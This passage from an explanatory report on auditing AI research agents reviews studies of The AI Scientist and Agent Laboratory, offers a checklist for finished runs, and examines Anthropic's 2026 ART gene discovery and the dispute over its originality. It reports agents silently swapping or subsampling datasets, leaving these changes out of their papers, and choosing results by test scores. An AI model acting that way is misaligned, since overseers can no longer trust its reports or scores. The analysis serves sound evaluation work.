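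**Leaking or replacing data.** Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a legitimate method should score at most about 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist reported between 97% and 100% because it had used only part of the dataset or made up its own, not because it had trained on the test data. The papers didn't always mention the change of dataset.

**Choosing a flattering metric.** Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which of the two metrics the prompt listed first, and The AI Scientist sometimes replaced both with others. Neither system deliberately picked the metric that made its results look best.

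**Selecting on the test results.** A test set gives a fair estimate only if it plays no part in choosing the method. Suppose five methods are all 70% accurate, and chance moves each test score by about two points. The highest of the five scores will average about 72.3%, even though no method is better than the others. To check whether the systems chose candidates by their test scores, Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidates and reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. After the reversal, The AI Scientist chose that candidate 49% of the time, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory chose it 10% of the time, up from 1%.

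They then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for these faults in a set of projects, half of which contained one. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

This is strong evidence for keeping the logs, but it gives little support for leaving the audit to a model. Even with all the files, the auditor missed about 22% of the faults and raised a false alarm for 30% of the sound projects. If only 10 of 100 projects had a fault, it would flag about eight of those and 27 sound ones, so a person would still have to check each flag. Luo and colleagues also planted some of the faults themselves, and those may be easier or harder to spot than faults that arise naturally.

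### Would newer models do better?

The models in these studies are no longer the best available. Si and colleagues used a model from 2024, and neither Kirgis and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra as the research agent. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with Opus 5 and Fable 5.

Some evidence suggests that agents will improve. In pilot runs with reasoning switched off, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers. OpenAI's success rates rose during 2026, and its agents have since produced the Navier–Stokes proof described in the previous section, which is far beyond anything in the shadow evaluations. But people had posed that problem long before, and mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct, so the agents didn't have to decide what would count as a worthwhile answer.

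Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the TabPFN study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. This agent found and used real data that had shifted over time or between settings, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. Like the earlier agents, though, it ran experiments that were too small, made no new contribution, and managed its budget badly. They had spent too little, while it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

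Better models will probably help with some faults more than others. A stronger model might run a quick pilot before proposing an idea, which could narrow the gap that Si and colleagues found. But if a scaffold shows the test scores to the part that selects the winner, a better model may exploit them more effectively, so the developer has to fix the scaffold.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and work with less supervision. Until there is independent evidence that such a system works, a research group can run its own small shadow evaluation by giving the agent a question whose answer the group has found but not yet published, then grading the result. The group should first check that the provider won't train on the question or the data.

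### A checklist for a finished run

1. **Collect the full record.** This includes the brief, the code, the data, the complete logs and every message that a person sent during the run. Without those messages, nobody can say how much of the result came from the agent.

2. **Count all the attempts.** Compare the experiments in the log with those in the report. A report that mentions only the successful tests hides how many chances the agent had to get a lucky result.

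3. **Check which data the agent used.** Compare the number of rows in each analysis with the number in the original file, and look for code that creates or samples data. A result that is better than the data should allow is a reason to stop and investigate.

4. **Find out how the agent chose the winner.** If it saw the test results before choosing, the reported score is too high. Test the winner on data that the agent has never used.

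5. **Read the negative results.** For each hypothesis that the agent dropped, check whether the test was large enough to detect a realistic effect. If it wasn't, the hypothesis is still open. An agent that reports no failures at all has probably left some out.

6. **Compare the first draft with the last.** If the claims became narrower while the experiments stayed the same, the agent may have dealt with criticism by adding caveats. Decide whether what remains is still worth knowing.

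7. **Have someone else repeat the work.** Running the agent's code again shows only that the code works. Kirgis and colleagues' agents supplied code to reproduce every result, and the graders still rejected both papers. Running the same brief in fresh sessions shows whether the agent reaches the same conclusion again, though every session may share the same mistake. The best test is for another group to write its own analysis from the description and apply it to new data.

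## A worked case: the enzyme search by Claude agents in 2026

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a previously undescribed set of genes in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. It was the first result from the company's biology group, which had formed that spring and had its own laboratory. Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same genes for four years and had shared their unpublished work with Claude.

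A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and some bacteria use such enzymes to detect invading viruses. A repeat array is a stretch of DNA in which similar sequences recur at regular intervals. In CRISPR, for example, the array encodes the RNA guides that direct a cutting enzyme to its target.

The agents reported a system with a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene beside it and a repeat array. Anthropic calls the system ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptase.

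### The brief and its five examples

Anthropic's biologists told Claude to search a massive database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, according to CNN's reporting on Scripps News. They also gave it five known examples. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a New York Times article in the Irish Times, describes the data as DNA, mostly of microbes and viruses, from the ocean, soil and other habitats. Scientists know the function of only a fraction of these genes.

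People chose the enzyme family and the data, and left the agents to judge what was interesting. Because the agents started from raw sequences, they could find genes that no paper discusses. The five examples in the brief may have drawn them toward similar enzymes.

According to the Irish Times article, the scientists did not describe the precise prompts they had used. A month earlier, Anthropic had published the prompts for its protein-design test. The wording matters because biologists already knew that reverse transcriptases in bacteria often work with a partner protein and with RNAs made from neighbouring DNA, as Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in their technical report on the search, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. That arrangement is close to the layout of ART. A prompt that told the agents to look for partners and RNAs would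 have given them an outline of the answer, while a prompt that asked only for interesting enzymes would have left them to work it out or recall it from the literature.

### From 1.9 billion clusters to 20 reports

All the agents ran on Claude Mythos 5. For each task, one agent planned and did the work, and a second reviewed it. Agents could also open new tasks as they worked. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) gives the exact counts from the technical report, which differ slightly from the rounded counts in the announcement.

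| Stage | Announcement | Technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | About 950 | 949 |
| Running time | 21 hours | 21.5 hours |
| Tokens | 210 million | 215.6 million |
| Reverse transcriptases collected | Over 200,000 | About 200,000 clusters |
| Candidates | About 3,500 | 3,564 |
| Reports for human review | 20 | 19 |

The search started from 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. Constantin calls the 3,500 candidates "partner families", which suggests that the agents were scoring groups of genes that sit beside the enzymes. A gene that repeatedly appears next to a reverse transcriptase probably works with it, so this is a sensible way to look for new systems. Some news accounts instead describe the candidates as enzymes.

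The agents can't have looked closely at most of the sequences they collected. They used 215.6 million tokens for 200,000 enzyme clusters, or about 1,100 tokens per cluster, including planning, code and review. The DNA around a single gene can be thousands of letters long. The agents must have relied on the software they wrote to sort the sequences, and read the DNA themselves in only a small share of cases.

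Anthropic says an experienced scientist could need weeks to months for this kind of analysis. That seems plausible, though the company hasn't reported timing its agents against a specialist using the same database.

### How one agent noticed the repeats

ART came from what Constantin calls a side path. An agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual reverse transcriptase and wrote that it could see a repeat pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats and measured the gaps between them (Goel, 2026, *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*). It then compared the pattern with known systems, searched the literature for an earlier description and filed a report.

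Each array holds 3 to 21 copies of a repeating unit about 200 letters long, for a total length of roughly 600 to 4,200 letters. The arrays lack the cas genes that accompany CRISPR arrays, so a program that looked only for CRISPR's usual components would have missed them.

Yoon and colleagues argue more generally that language models are useful for mining DNA databases because they can help read the sequences. Conventional software sorts sequences by features that someone chose in advance, so it misses other kinds of oddities. A specialist can notice those oddities but can't read billions of sequences.

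The clue was familiar. Biologists first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA, long before anyone used it to edit genes. More recently, the CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang's laboratory found a family of systems called TIGR-Tas, mostly in bacteriophages. The McGovern Institute at MIT reports that this family stood out because of its regularly spaced repeats. A model that has read this literature has good reason to look closely at regular repeats in a phage. The agent found an unfamiliar object by looking for a well-known sign, and it might have ignored an equally important system that didn't resemble anything well known.

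Yoon and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Mythos 5 and attributed the agent's behaviour to specific signals that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it more plausible that the model could recognise the array without having read about it. It doesn't rule out that the model had read about it, because a model that could recognise such arrays and also remembered this one would presumably show the same signals.

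### What the laboratory tested

Anthropic's scientists synthesised the system and found that the array produces a set of separate short RNAs. Published data from an infection experiment show that the phage makes a lot of them. There is much less evidence for the other parts of the account.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The array produces distinct short RNAs | Anthropic's laboratory experiments support this |
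| The phage makes these RNAs during infection | In a *Staphylococcus* phage, they reached 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection |
| The reverse transcriptase is active | Not shown |
| The enzyme works on the array's RNAs | Not shown |
| The system cuts, copies or edits DNA | Not shown, only suggested by its resemblance to other systems |
| The system helps the phage | Unknown |

The 8% figure is striking for such a small part of a large virus and is hard to explain as an accident. But the RNAs could have a function unrelated to the neighboring enzyme. Showing that the enzyme copies them would require a direct biochemical test.

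Anthropic compares ART with gene-editing tools because only a handful of other known systems share its features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. That is a small number of systems on which to base a prediction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nonetheless wrote on X that the company suspected "a new gene editing mechanism", and shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement. Goel's headline presented the suspicion as fact, although the article reports that the function is unknown. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results were very interesting but preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing.

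### How much of the work was Claude's

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes an autonomous discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The technical report gives a more detailed account, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares that account with the company's public statements. The search ran without human intervention until the agents delivered their reports. In the later analysis, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code".

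| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the enzyme family and the five examples | Anthropic's scientists |
| Planning and running the search | The agents |
| Noticing the repeats and looking for precedents | One agent |
| Reviewing the reports | Anthropic's scientists |
| Analysing ART further | Claude, under the scientists' direction |
| Laboratory experiments | Anthropic's scientists |

The announcement also says that the scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". This is accurate for the search, but the scientists also directed the later analysis. Amodei's description of the system as found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude" fits the technical report better.

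Reviewing the 19 reports was a substantial contribution, because it meant deciding which of them deserved months of laboratory work. The reviewers were unusually well qualified. Ilya Finkelstein, who studies molecular biology at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and domain experts. Yoon, the lead author, used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. A less experienced group might have followed up a different report, or none.

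Still, the agents did a substantial part of the work unattended. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that the system was given a broad direction and had to pick out what was interesting in the data on its own. He considers this a real change from asking a model to analyse a given dataset. He added that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

### Ten more runs

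One success can't show how reliably the agents would find ART again. Ten further search runs missed the array.

If those runs had the same brief, model and budget as the first, the agents succeeded once in eleven attempts, or about 9% of the time. With so few runs, the true rate is very uncertain. The standard exact method gives a 95% interval with these limits:

- The lower limit is the rate p at which eleven runs would produce at least one success only 2.5% of the time. Solving 1 − (1 − p)¹¹ = 0.025 gives about 0.2%.
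- The upper limit is the rate at which eleven runs would produce one success or none only 2.5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)¹¹ + 11p(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025 gives about 41%.

These limits have very different practical consequences. For a 95% chance of at least one find, we need the smallest n for which 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is at least 0.95. The table uses the time and tokens of the original run.

| True rate per run | Runs needed | Time if run one after another | Tokens |
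|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 6 | 5 days | 1.3 billion |
| 1 in 11 | 32 | 29 days | 6.9 billion |
| 2% | 149 | 133 days | 32 billion |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 3.7 years | 323 billion |

Running the searches in parallel would save time but not tokens.

Even the estimate of 1 in 11 is probably too high. Nobody would have repeated the search for ART if the first run had not found it, so the first run was certain to count as a success whatever the true rate. If the true rate is p, counting that success along with ten repeats gives an average estimate of (1 + 10p)/11. For a true rate of 2%, that is 10.9%, more than five times too high. The estimate can never fall below 9.1%, however low the true rate is.

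The fairer estimate of the success rate uses only the ten runs after the first. None of them succeeded, so the 95% interval is 0% to about 31%. If those runs had less time or a different brief than the first, neither estimate applies to the original search.

A run can fail because its agents never open the right stretch of DNA, or because they open it and overlook the repeats. Giving a model the sequence tests only whether it recognises the repeats. A model could pass that test every time and still miss ART in most searches, because the array sits beside a rare enzyme among 200,000 clusters. If runs fail because agents never open the right stretch, it might be better to spend the money on having agents read more of the DNA than on repeating the whole search. A group that now knows what to look for could also write a simple program that flags long repeats near any reverse transcriptase.

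The rate for ART also differs from the rate for useful discoveries, because a run that misses ART may report something else that is just as good. Measuring the rate for useful discoveries would require specialists to grade the reports from every run without knowing which run produced each one. Eleven runs with 19 reports each would give them 209 to read, which would take one person about five weeks at an hour per report.

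### What others had already found

The enzyme was already known, as Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* traces it to a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* on MarsHill, a jumbo phage (one with an unusually large genome). That paper described the reverse transcriptase and the non-coding region beside it. Amodei also acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system similar in some ways.

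Anthropic's claim to novelty therefore rests on the repeats in that region and on the partner protein. PJ Media's *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (2026) quotes the company's statement that Claude "appears to be the first" to notice them.

Mestre says that his group, which nicknamed the systems "jumbotrons", had found both more than a year earlier. He came across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022 while looking for new reverse transcriptases. *UG/Abi*, his earlier paper with Gao and colleagues, had surveyed a diverse family of reverse transcriptases in bacteria. He did some consulting for ReNegade Therapeutics, then moved to Copenhagen to study the phage enzymes further. The company's 2023 patent filing covers several reverse transcriptases, including the ones he had found, and names him as a co-inventor.

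Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco, supports this account. He told the New York Times that his group had been talking with Mestre about the systems for years, and that "many of us know about these systems". Anthropic replied that it was not aware of any earlier published work describing ART. Both statements can be true because Mestre's group had not published its findings. The patent might have led a searcher to the enzymes, but it may not mention the repeats beside them.

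Zhang, who reviewed the preprint for Anthropic's announcement, called the arrays "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating further. Mestre doesn't dispute that the finding is interesting. Zhang co-authored Mestre's earlier survey, so he knew the field well, but his quoted comments don't address who found the arrays first.

### Did Mestre's drafts influence the search?

Mestre had used Claude for about three years for coding, drafting manuscripts and other tasks. He says he gave it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on jumbotrons, and that he and his colleagues uploaded further details. The New York Times reviewed messages, figures and records of his conversations with Claude, and reported that they seem to show extensive use of it in his research. This is good evidence that Claude received the material, but it doesn't show whether any of it reached a later model.

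Mestre is suspicious for two reasons. Jumbotrons are rare, and their RNA genes are hard to tell apart from random sequence, so he doubts that agents could have found them so quickly. He was also struck by the choice of supporting data, which came from a 2022 experiment that recorded the viral RNA in bacteria infected with jumbo phages. Anthropic's scientists say that Claude retrieved the raw data independently. Mestre's group had analysed the same data a year earlier and had told Claude about it.

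The overlap in data is weaker evidence than it first appears, because anyone who finds an array in a *Staphylococcus* phage will want to know whether the phage copies it into RNA, and a public dataset of that phage's RNA is the obvious place to look. Mestre acknowledged that coincidences happen and that everyone in the field does more or less the same things. The speed of the search is also hard to interpret, because ten other runs of about the same kind apparently found nothing in the array's place.

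In a statement on 27 September, Anthropic said that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that the company's molecular biology team had no access to them. This denial goes further than OpenAI's in the Navier–Stokes dispute because it covers training as well as access. An outside reviewer would still want to confirm that "transcripts" includes uploaded files, such as a draft dissertation, and anything derived from them.

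By October, Mestre had come to find it more plausible that the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He told CNN that he was not claiming Anthropic had deliberately taken his work and could not demonstrate that it had. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

| Explanation | Points in its favour | Points against it |
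|---|---|---|
| The agents found the array independently | Yoon and colleagues say the session transcripts show an agent reading the DNA and recognising the repeats, a well-known clue | Mestre doubts that agents could find such a rare system so quickly |
| The model had learned from Mestre's drafts | Mestre shared the drafts with Claude, and both groups used the same RNA data | Anthropic denies training on user transcripts |
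| The scientists steered the search more than the announcement implies | The prompts are undisclosed, and most of the authors are specialists | Anthropic says that people did not intervene during the search |

The ten failed runs count slightly in favour of the first explanation. If the model had known about jumbotrons in detail, or the brief had pointed toward jumbo phages, the agents should have found the array more than once, assuming the later runs had the same model and brief. But the failed runs don't rule out a faint memory of Mestre's work, which might not have led an agent to the right place but could have made the repeats seem more important once an agent was there by chance.

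The prompts and the agent's log could settle only part of this, as in the Navier–Stokes dispute. Publishing the prompts would be easy, but finding out what the model had learned would require searching its training data for words such as "jumbotron".

An easier test would be to give Mythos 5 the name of the enzyme or the phage, but no tools or sequence, and ask it to describe the neighbouring DNA. A detailed and correct description of the repeats would suggest that they were covered in its training data. The test would have to use the version of the model that ran the search, since a later version's training data may include the announcement and news coverage of ART.

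Finkelstein said that different groups often converge on the same result, but he called the allegation serious and expected many scientists to hesitate to give unpublished work to these tools. Mestre started using Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for researchers, the month before the announcement and is already moving his projects to other models.

*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, a Google paper from October 2026, cites the technical report on ART as a bioRxiv preprint. Anthropic's announcement, as updated on 28 October, still describes the system's function as unknown.
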